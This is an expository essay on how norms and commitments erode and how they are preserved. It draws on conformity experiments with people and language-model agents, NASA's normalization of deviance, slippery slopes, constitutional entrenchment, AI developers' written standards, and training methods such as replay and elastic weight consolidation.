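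Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used the same illusion to test whether a false norm would outlast the people who started it. In one version, three of the four group members were the researchers' confederates, who reported movements of 15 to 16 inches. People judging without confederates reported about 4. After each set of judgements, one member left and a newcomer joined. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, recount that estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version, though traces of the norm survived for several generations after the last confederate had gone. Jacobs and Campbell had expected their strongest version to create a lasting tradition, but the number of confederates made little clear difference.

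MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too extreme and too narrow to last. They repeated the experiment with groups of four high school students and two wider norms, 9–15 inches and 15–21 inches. The confederates left one at a time, and eight more generations followed. Groups that never had confederates typically estimated 4 to 6 inches.

| Generation after the last confederate left | Estimates within 9–15 inches | Estimates within 15–21 inches |
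|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

When the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever met a confederate, yet 72% of their estimates still fell within the more moderate norm. The norm could fade without anyone rejecting it. Jacobs and Campbell proposed that each newcomer judged a little lower than the others, and the next newcomer learned from those lower estimates. The normalization of deviance in organisations involves a similar series of small steps. There were only two groups for each norm, so the exact pace is uncertain, but the difference between the norms is large.

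An arbitrary norm can last much longer if nothing else is easier. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which three people each chose a number from 0 to 10, without talking, so that their numbers added up to a target. Groups that started with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, although other procedures would have worked just as well. This suggests that a commitment is more at risk when it takes effort to keep, and correcting a mistaken user usually takes more effort than agreeing.

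### Chains of learners

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) explained mathematically why such chains tend towards what learners find natural. Each learner sees examples d from the previous learner, infers the rule h behind them, and produces examples for the next. The prior p(h) is how plausible a learner finds each rule before seeing any examples. The learner combines this prior with the examples using Bayes' rule, then adopts rule h with probability p(h|d).

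Suppose one learner's rule follows the prior. The probability that the next learner adopts rule h′ is then

Σ_d p(h′|d) · Σ_h p(d|h)p(h) = Σ_d p(h′|d)p(d) = p(h′)

The next learner's rule therefore follows the prior too. Under mild conditions, the chain reaches this state wherever it starts.

Suppose each new member of a support team learns how to treat mistaken customers from a single answer by the previous member. The rule is either to correct people plainly or to soften the correction, and members follow their own rule in 90% of their answers. Before seeing an answer, newcomers think there is a 20% chance that plain correction is the rule. If the first member corrects plainly as a rule, the second has a 63% chance of adopting that rule, the third 43% and the sixth 23%. In the long run, the chance falls to 20%. Showing each newcomer more answers would slow the decline but wouldn't change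 the long-run figure.

The endpoint depends on how learners choose. If each newcomer always adopted whichever rule seemed more likely, they would copy the answer they saw, and plain correction would end up at 50%. The derivation also assumes that learners get all their evidence from the previous learner. A written rule that every newcomer reads would add evidence that the chain can't distort.

The moving-light results fit this account, since estimates drifted towards what people reported when confederates had not influenced them. But a natural norm can still be wrong, as the 4-inch estimate was, because the light never moved.

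### Two reasons to conform

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational conformity, where people follow a group because they think the others know better, from normative conformity, where they follow it because they want its approval. The moving-light experiment is mainly evidence of informational conformity, because people in a dark room have no better guide than each other's estimates. They also kept the group's range when alone, which suggests that the group had changed what they believed.

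Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are better evidence of normative conformity. He asked people to match the lengths of lines after confederates had unanimously given a wrong answer. The task was easy to do alone, but about 37% of judgements showed the group's influence, according to MacNeil and Sherif. In *The Power of Social Influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers reduced it to 25%, which suggests that some had known the right answer but not given it. Others may have doubted their own judgement. When Deutsch and Gerard let people answer anonymously, errors fell but didn't disappear, so both kinds of conformity probably played a part.

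Someone who conforms for approval may return to an earlier commitment as soon as the group stops watching, whereas someone the group has persuaded will not. We can't tell from public behaviour alone which has happened. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler note the related difficulty that a society's norms may not reflect its members' current attitudes.

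### How large a committed minority must be

People also conform when they need to do the same thing as everyone else. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) paid members of ten online groups to agree on a name. Once a group had settled on one, confederates joined and always used a different name. They failed to change the group's choice when they made up less than 25% of the group, but at about 25% the group abruptly switched to the new name.

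A simple calculation shows where such a threshold can come from. Let c be the committed share of a large group and x the share of ordinary members using the new name. The chance that someone's next partner uses it is c + (1−c)x. Suppose ordinary members remember their last 11 partners and use whichever name most of them used. If c is below about 24%, the new name spreads to at most roughly a tenth of ordinary members and then stops. Above 24%, each increase in x causes another, until everyone has switched. If people remember only five partners, the threshold falls to about 17%, because a short run of meetings with committed members can make someone switch.

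The threshold therefore varies with the setting. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites theoretical estimates of 10% to 40% and real-world estimates from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. The members of Centola's groups also had no reason to prefer one name to another except to match their partners. People who care about a norm for its own sake should be harder to sway.

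### Conventions among language models

Ashery and colleagues had language models play a similar naming game. In the main version, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. All four models tested reached a shared convention, three of them within about 15 rounds.

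The group could favour a letter that its members did not favour when tested alone. Given only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is consistent with no preference. But after two failed matches in which they had played each letter once, they favoured M. Agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while those with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third meeting M was ahead, and successful matches then reinforced its lead. Testing agents one at a time, without any history, would not have revealed this bias.

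Committed minorities could overturn conventions among models too, but the share of committed agents needed varied widely. One agent in 48 (2%) was enough to change a weak convention among Llama 3 agents, whereas overturning a strong one among Llama 2 agents took 67% of the group. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The simple calculation above, by contrast, gives a single threshold for each memory length, whichever name the group adopts first. These models had tipping points, as human groups do, but the thresholds depended heavily on how the models reacted to particular letters. Ashery and colleagues say that the collective bias appears to be specific to language models, and call for tests on people.

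Critics have argued that the models might be reproducing training text about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this objection doesn't account for the collective bias and the tipping points. The bias is the stronger evidence, because text about naming games could teach a model to match its partners but wouldn't obviously teach it that M should beat Q. Tipping points are weaker evidence because they are a well-known result in the same literature.

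Agents may also agree with their neighbours without the whole group agreeing. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks where each could meet only three others. In the more clustered networks, pairs ended up matching about nine times in ten, but more rival conventions survived than in the other networks. Longer memories also left more conventions in place. An agent in a clustered network could receive almost only approval for a convention that agents elsewhere had rejected.

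Human groups may respond to memory differently from models. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert point out that people in earlier experiments often coordinated best with intermediate memory, whereas more memory steadily increased fragmentation among the models. But the human experiments they cite used cooperation games with conflicting interests, so the difference may come from the task.

### Models that conform in public

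Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, adapted the distinction between the two kinds of conformity for models. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple, and that it privately preferred one of them. Several participants then said they preferred the other fruit. They told the model either that the ballot was secret or that the group would see how each person voted.

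Four of the six models changed their vote more often in the named ballot. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot alone but conformed much more when the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't conform in either case. The researchers tested informational conformity by telling the models that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its lighting and wall colour. This increased conformity in five of the six.

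Secrecy and evaluation affect many models roughly as they affect people. The models may have learned from human writing how people vote when others are watching, so this doesn't show that they want approval. The researchers found that the two conditions changed Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity in different directions, at least in its earlier layers, but the cause could be either the different information in the prompts or a different reason for conforming. The researchers also ran each prompt 120 times, but they set three of the models to give their most likely answer every time, so many of the repetitions add little information.

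Accepting a banana doesn't require giving up a commitment, but the experiment's method is useful to developers. An assistant could be told that its colleagues want to let a user's medical mistake pass, then asked to vote on whether to correct it, once by name and once in secret. If it voted to correct the user only in secret, it would have kept its commitment, but the commitment would do little good in a group.

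### Stable individuals in a distorted population

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, simulated a more varied society of about 1,200 characters created from respondents to the World Values Survey. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. The characters talked in pairs about subjects such as the retirement age, had about six conversations each, and kept summaries of what had happened. Another model judged their values in the first two conversations and over their whole history.

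| Model | Characters that drifted | Traditional and survival-oriented (10.3% assigned) | Balanced on both scales (19.8% assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 37.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |

The final population looked very different from the intended one, but few characters drifted, and drift explains little of the difference. With Gemini, the traditional and survival-oriented group grew by 27 percentage points. Even if every character that drifted had joined that group, they would account for less than 4 of those points. More than half of the characters had failed to express their assigned values from the start. Characters with a persuasive style were especially likely to fail, and removing details such as age and religion from the prompt helped GPT-4o and Gemini considerably.

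The drift figures may be somewhat low because the whole history includes the first two conversations, which dilutes any later change. Still, the experiment shows that a developer needs to compare a population with its intended values as well as with its own earlier behaviour, because a group that starts with the wrong values and keeps them will pass a test for drift.

### Groups with extremist members

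In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents with fixed, extreme views among 99 ordinary ones. In an election scenario, the extremists insisted the system was rigged and campaigned for an outsider. All the agents rated six attitudes, such as willingness to share unverified claims, on seven-point scales. The average rating moved towards the extremists' position by 2.78 points with GPT-5.5, 2.89 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.86 with Qwen3.6-Plus.

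Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved almost as far at first, by 2.53 points after one round, but the shift fell to 1.15 after the second round and 0.90 after the fifth. The ordinary agents had reversed most of their initial movement even though the extremists were still there. All four models would have looked alike if measured only after the first round. The runs with the other three models stopped after two rounds because their answers had nearly stopped changing. Those models might have moved back later, but they showed little sign of it in the second round, when Claude moved back the most.

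It's unclear how much of the shift the extremists caused, because Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey taken before any interaction, not with a group that interacted without extremists. In a separate financial-crisis scenario, ordinary agents moved by 2.79 points with one extremist and 2.76 with ten. A single extremist may be enough to cause the shift, or the ordinary agents may have talked one another into a panic even without one.

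Their repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, did have a proper control. Adding agents that always defected reduced GPT-5.5's cooperation rate from 95.4% to 83.0%. If there were five such agents, as in the other standard runs, their own defections account for about 5 percentage points of the drop. The rest came from ordinary agents cooperating less. They may have been sensibly protecting themselves, having learned that some partners would exploit them.

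### How far the comparison goes

Similar behaviour in two groups can have different causes, so Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026, *Behavior is Not Enough*) measured agents' reported expectations as well as their actions. Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. Each had 10 tokens and could contribute some to a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed, so it did better individually by keeping its tokens, although everyone gained if all contributed.

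After each round, the researchers privately asked the agents what others typically contributed and what a member ought to contribute. Asking these questions and including the answers in later prompts raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, so measuring the norm helped to create it. When the agents could also talk, they came to agree closely about what others contributed (standard deviation about 0.10 tokens), but less closely about what members ought to contribute (about 0.32 tokens). High contributions can therefore depend more on shared expectations of what others will do than on agreement about what they should do.

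The researchers then replaced four of the twelve agents with ones that had a much lower standard. When the newcomers arrived in round 20, the gap between them and the existing members almost closed within five rounds. When they arrived in round 10, part of the gap remained after five rounds, so the longer-established norm was more resilient. Unlike Centola's confederates, these newcomers could change their standards, so the result doesn't show that a norm would survive if a third of the group never changed theirs.

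Most of these tasks have little to do with moral commitments. Letters, names and fruit are interchangeable, and the investment game described earlier gave agents little reason to think that joining in was wrong. MacNeil and Sherif warn that judging a moving light doesn't involve people the way politics or religion does, and that attitudes on those subjects can last for generations even when circumstances no longer suit them. Franzen and Mader's replication comes somewhat closer to testing such attitudes, since people's answers about political statements followed the group 38% of the time, although agreeing aloud with a statement in a laboratory isn't the same as giving up a principle.

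Another limitation of the experiments on models is that the simulated citizens got their values from a prompt, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether a group could erode a value instilled by training. People in Sherif's groups also kept the group's standard when they judged alone, whereas an agent with fixed parameters loses it when someone deletes its history. A group's norm can outlast that history if a developer trains a later model on the group's conversations or gives them to a new agent. The new agent is then like Jacobs and Campbell's newcomers, learning the norm from members who may never have met the people who began it.

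## Organisations and law: how commitments erode and how rules preserve them

The planted norms in the moving-light experiments lasted only as long as group members passed them on. Organisations usually write down their standards and employ experts to check them, but those standards can still weaken in small steps.

### Normalization of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in a booster rocket had failed, and hot gas had leaked through. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, and the night before the launch some had argued against launching in such cold weather. The official inquiry and the press blamed managers for knowingly overriding these objections under pressure to keep to the schedule.

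The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, rejected that explanation after ten years of research. She found that managers and engineers alike had come to believe the shuttle was safe to fly. NASA hadn't ignored the erosion. It had dealt with each new sign of trouble in much the same way:

1. Engineers noticed a sign of possible danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledged it.
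3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

Each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so every accepted anomaly became the new baseline. Between 1977 and 1986, NASA's view of how much the joint could safely move went from cautious to very risky, but nobody decided to lower the standard. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance and described it as "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

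If reviewers each time accept damage up to 10% worse than the previous review allowed, 24 reviews can raise the limit almost tenfold. If they always measured the 10% from the original limit, the total increase would never exceed 10%. The same compounding happens when a developer resets the reference policy after every round of training.

Safe shuttle flights made the risk of disaster look smaller than it was. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and NASA came to accept the problem because the shuttle kept returning. But those returns were weak evidence of safety. Even if every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there was about a 38% chance that all 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last would succeed.

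The erosion also didn't stand out. Vaughan's chapter *System Effects* explains that the shuttle was still experimental, so many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Engineers who saw anomalies all the time had little reason to treat the erosion as a warning. In the same way, NASA later became used to foam breaking off the fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

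### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, although the crew of a radar aircraft was controlling both flights (US General Accounting Office, *Operation Provide Comfort*, 1997). Scott Snook, an army officer, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and used the term "practical drift" for the way everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

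In Snook's account, planners write rules for a whole operation, and each unit then adapts them to its own work. The helicopter crews, for example, routinely stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Such habits do little harm while the units rarely depend on one another. When the units suddenly have to depend on one another, each expects the others to follow the original rules.

NASA's reviewers recorded each anomaly and accepted it. In practical drift, by contrast, the written rule stays the same, and people may depart from it without ever meeting to discuss the change. An AI company could drift this way if its training team dropped a check because it expected the testers to catch any problem, while the testers had dropped the same check because training rarely caused one.

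Accident histories are good evidence of how a standard fell, because investigators can read dated memos and question the people involved. Vaughan's single case shows that a standard can fall without anyone intending it. Such histories can't show how often this happens or how often it causes harm, because researchers usually pick organisations that failed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 organisations gradually relax a safety rule and the other 100 don't. If 1% of each group has a serious accident, nine of the ten inquiries will find a history of relaxed rules, even though relaxing them made no difference to the accident rate. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important warning look more obvious than it was at the time.

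### Slippery slopes without bad faith

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) examines a similar process in legislation. It describes several ways one decision can make a larger one more likely later, even if nobody planned the sequence.

Commitments can erode through small-change tolerance, where people accept a series of changes that they would have rejected as a single step. Objecting to a minor change can also be embarrassing. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagines someone who chooses a candidate because of a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. A neighbour who doesn't expect the ban to lead to anything broader may think this person a bit extreme. If many people keep quiet for fear of looking extreme, each small step meets little opposition.

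The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that people often assume a law's justification must be sound because the law exists, and may then accept other proposals with the same justification. It quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who supported a total gun ban and saw the US ban on assault weapons as a way to get the public used to regulation. He described a deliberate strategy, but the law could have changed attitudes in the same way even if its supporters had wanted only to ban assault weapons.

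Majority voting can also produce a slope without changing anyone's attitudes. Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, lists "multi-peaked preferences" among the causes. For example, a town might choose between no street cameras, live cameras that don't record, and cameras that do. Three equal groups rank these options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
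|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | Live cameras | No cameras | Recording cameras |
| Security-minded | Recording cameras | Live cameras | No cameras |
| Thrifty | No cameras | Recording cameras | Live cameras |

The thrifty group doesn't want cameras but thinks any the town buys should be useful. Two groups vote for live cameras over none, and later two groups vote to make them record. The town ends up with recording cameras, although two of the three groups would rather have none. One of those two is the moderates, who voted for the first step and like this outcome least. This is another Condorcet cycle, like the one among the assistant's raters.

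A slippery slope can also arise from the reasons people give for their actions. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually need a justification, and that justification may cover more than the original case. If a company lets its assistant ignore a grieving user's mistake because a correction would be upsetting, the same reason applies to anxious and angry users.

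Critics reply that people can stop partway. Volokh's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* discusses the objection that anyone who can tell two policies apart now should be able to tell them apart later. The mechanisms above partly answer this objection, because the later decision may involve different attitudes, costs or voters. But these sequences often do stop. Congress let the assault weapons ban expire in 2004, and the Supreme Court struck down a handgun ban in Washington, DC, in 2008, so the sequence Krauthammer hoped for didn't happen. Sequences with many steps are also less likely to finish. If each of ten steps had an independent 80% chance of following the last, the whole sequence would happen only about 11% of the time.

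### How law slows change

Constitutions entrench some rules, making them harder to change than ordinary laws. They commonly do this by requiring a supermajority, such as two thirds of the votes, or a delay between proposing a change and approving it.

These methods have different effects. Suppose support for repealing a rule varies randomly from one parliament to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If average support is 45%, repeal occasionally has a short-lived majority. If it is 60%, repeal has a lasting one. The table gives the chance that an attempt at repeal succeeds:

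| Requirement | Average support 45% | Average support 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, one vote | 27% | 89% |
| Simple majority in two successive parliaments | 7% | 80% |
| Two-thirds majority, one vote | 0.3% | 20% |

Delay stops most short-lived majorities and lets most lasting ones through. The two-thirds rule stops nearly all short-lived majorities, but it also blocks most attempts by lasting ones, so it is more likely to preserve a mistake. The calculation assumes that opinion in one parliament doesn't affect opinion in the next, and a delay gives less protection against a mood that outlasts it.

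Norway uses both methods. Members of parliament must propose a constitutional amendment soon after one general election, and parliament can vote on it only after the next, so voters have a chance to replace the people who proposed it. The amendment then needs two thirds of the votes to pass.

Precedent protects rules in court. Judges normally follow earlier decisions in similar cases, so a judge who disagrees with one must explain why the new case is different or, if the court has the power, openly overrule the earlier decision. Old judgements therefore keep influence that they would gradually lose if courts weighted decisions by recency.

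Even entrenched constitutions usually don't last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half survive more than 19 years. The Illinois News Bureau reported an average age of 16 years while the three researchers were still collecting data on some 760 constitutions. Such figures depend partly on how researchers count constitutions still in force, because their final age is unknown. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100 years.

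*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that wars and other crises made constitutions more likely to fail. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) concludes that flexibility, specificity and the inclusion of different groups can help them last. Ginsburg and Melton consider ease of amendment the best feature of Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814. They argue that people will replace a constitution that is too rigid to adapt.

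This research includes constitutions that survived, so it avoids the main weakness of accident histories. It still can't fully separate cause from effect, since political stability may make a constitution easier both to amend and to keep.

Flexibility also preserves a constitution without preserving every commitment in it. Norway's original constitution barred Jews from entering the country, a clause that should never have been there. Parliament removed it in 1851, which helped the constitution survive.

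The interpretation of a text can change while its wording stays the same, so checking that a commitment is still in the document won't detect the change. The US Supreme Court accepted racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it in public schools in 1954, although the constitutional guarantee of "equal protection of the laws" hadn't changed. Interpretation can also change gradually. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* notes that legal rules are often vague at the margins, which lets judges extend a precedent one borderline case at a time.

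### Written standards for AI models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude give developers a written standard that doesn't change when a model is trained on user ratings. If that training changes the model's parameters, its developer can still compare the model with the original text.

The developers can amend these texts themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that people from a broad range of departments approve the final version. It describes no supermajority requirement, waiting period or outside veto. The company argues that published rules still constrain change, because it has to make any change explicit. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a public repository of the Spec's versions, which outsiders can compare.

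OpenAI has changed the Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describe five updates in less than 14 months:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Created a separate top level for rules that nobody can override in a conversation; added principles for agents |
| October 2025 | Expanded guidance on mental health and emotional reliance |
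| December 2025 | Added principles for users under 18 |
| August 2026 | Clarified how models should handle false premises |
| October 2026 | Reorganised the Spec around five values and removed most detailed style guidance |

The October 2026 version lets feedback change the model's style but limits its effect on objectivity. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI now treats a user's comments and context as evidence of the style that person prefers. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it expects the user to like it. Under this rule, an assistant shouldn't stop correcting people merely because they seem to enjoy agreement.

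The division depends on what OpenAI counts as style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious as if they were stylistic preferences. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the top level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this move but reports that it may make no practical difference. He finds the Spec's "red line" principles unchanged.

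Anthropic made a larger change in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company had previously trained Claude on a simple list of principles. The new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasons behind its values but also contains fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. It credits several Claude models as contributors. If a model's values had already drifted, its suggestions could carry some of that drift into the standard, so human review of those suggestions matters.

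Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all other guidance and training consistent with it. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution to produce training examples and rank answers. This does not by itself show that the trained values will last. Anthropic also promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models.

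*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against the Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a seven-point scale, and an answer complies if its median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. Guo and Wolfe note that older models are at a disadvantage because OpenAI has changed the Spec since training them.

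An overall score like this could easily hide a lost commitment. With fewer than three prompts per requirement, a model that completely stopped following one requirement would typically score only about 0.4 percentage points lower. The prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe present the tests as a complement to the more detailed evaluations that inform release decisions, not as a condition for release. The GPT-4o update had already shown that a written rule against flattery offers little protection if no release test enforces it.

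The standard could also weaken through revisions to the Spec. When training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable if the rule was wrong. But if the company regularly rewrote rules to match what its models already did, each departure could become the next baseline, as happened at NASA. Comparing each new version with much older ones, as well as with the previous one, would make this pattern easier to see.

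### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

Developers also make commitments about their own conduct. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards once its models reached certain capability levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which it announced and put into effect on 24 February 2026.

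In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
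- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds public but nonbinding safety goals and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

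Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders saw this as a broken promise, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company the way Ulysses was bound to the mast to resist the Sirens. If they did say this, outsiders had good reason to expect Anthropic to keep the commitment even when it became inconvenient.

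Anthropic made the change deliberately and gave its reasons, so it was a revision rather than value drift. The company could have changed the policy's meaning less visibly by keeping the old structure and text but defining the missing safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It argued that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

Anthropic revised the commitment openly, but that doesn't settle whether the revision was justified. The company was right that a promise it couldn't keep would have been a poor safeguard. But a commitment to pause matters most when competitors don't pause, and competition was one of the reasons for dropping it. A required delay or an outside veto would have made the commitment harder to abandon. It would also have held the company to safeguards it believed it might be unable to build alone.

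## Tests of training methods that preserve earlier values

A written standard can't stop later training from changing a model, so researchers have developed training methods to limit such changes. Some keep the old data, parameters or behaviour in place during new training. Others control what a model learns from new examples, or try to instil values that later training can't easily change.

### Replaying earlier data

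Replay means storing a sample of the old training data and mixing some of it into each new batch. When the new examples weaken an old behaviour, loss on the stored examples rises, and training pushes the model back toward that behaviour.

In the earlier two-parameter example, x (readiness to interrupt) and y (alertness to medical claims) must add up to 2 for full correction. Without replay, 20 steps of programming training reduce x from 1 to 0.12, and correction falls by 44%. With replay that counts medical examples as much as programming ones, x falls to 0.33 but y rises to 1.46, so correction falls by only 10%. The assistant learns the new task more slowly with replay, but with enough steps it reaches x = 0 and y = 2, where it does both tasks perfectly.

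Replay protects only the behaviours that the stored examples cover, so the developer must know in advance which commitments matter. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call replay the most direct remedy for forgetting, but note that it takes a lot of storage and can raise privacy problems. Good safety examples are also expensive to collect, so *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) studies which ones are most worth adding on a small budget. Replay can also make it harder to revise a behaviour. If the company decides that its assistant should stop correcting spelling in casual chat, it has to find and remove the stored examples that teach the old rule.

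*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared replay with other methods by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six preference datasets, one after another. The datasets covered following instructions, answering questions, helpfulness, harmlessness (in two datasets) and truthfulness. An AI judge scored the answers as a percentage. The table shows how much the score on each of the first five tasks changed between the end of training on that task and the end of all training.

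| Method | Change on earlier tasks | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Separate prompts for each task (L2P) | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| Training on all six datasets at once | – | 57.0 |

Replay reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it. The first column can mislead on its own. L2P forgot nothing but had the lowest final score because it learned so little. Elastic weight consolidation forgot more than unprotected training but had a higher final score because it initially learned the tasks better. Some of the datasets concern values, but the judge scored the quality of whole answers, so the results don't show whether the model kept any particular commitment.

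### Holding parameters near their old values

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, penalises changes to parameters in proportion to their importance for earlier tasks. After the old training, the developer records each parameter's value θ*_i and estimates its importance F_i, known as its Fisher information. F_i is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers on the old task, so it is large when a small change in the parameter would greatly alter those answers. New training then minimises

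L_new(θ) + (c/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_new is the loss on the new task and c sets the strength of the penalty.

In the two-parameter example, x and y are equally important (F = 1 for both). With c = 1, x settles at 0.5 and y stays at 1, so the assistant keeps 75% of its tendency to correct. With c = 9, x falls only to 0.9, so the assistant keeps 95% of that tendency, but programmers still get nearly all the interruptions they didn't want. EWC can't find the solution that satisfies both aims because its formula treats each parameter separately and penalises the rise in y that would offset the fall in x.

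EWC needs the old data only once, to estimate how important each weight is, but the developer still has to choose data that represents the commitment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether EWC preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three chat models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on general instructions, then maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, EWC cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama 3.1 and from 16.6% to 14.1% for Qwen3. The paper describes EWC as making Llama less safe, which those figures contradict. Llama did worse with EWC on a second set of harmful requests (31.0% against 27.8% without it), but the difference was small compared with the variation in the results.

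Weight averaging is simpler. The developer trains the model as usual and then mixes the new parameters with the old ones:

θ = (1−α)θ_old + αθ_new

With α = 0.5, the assistant in the example ends up with x = 0.56 and keeps 78% of its tendency to correct. This recovers half of the lost tendency and undoes half of what the assistant learned about programming. The method requires no old data or list of commitments, but it reduces wanted and unwanted changes alike.

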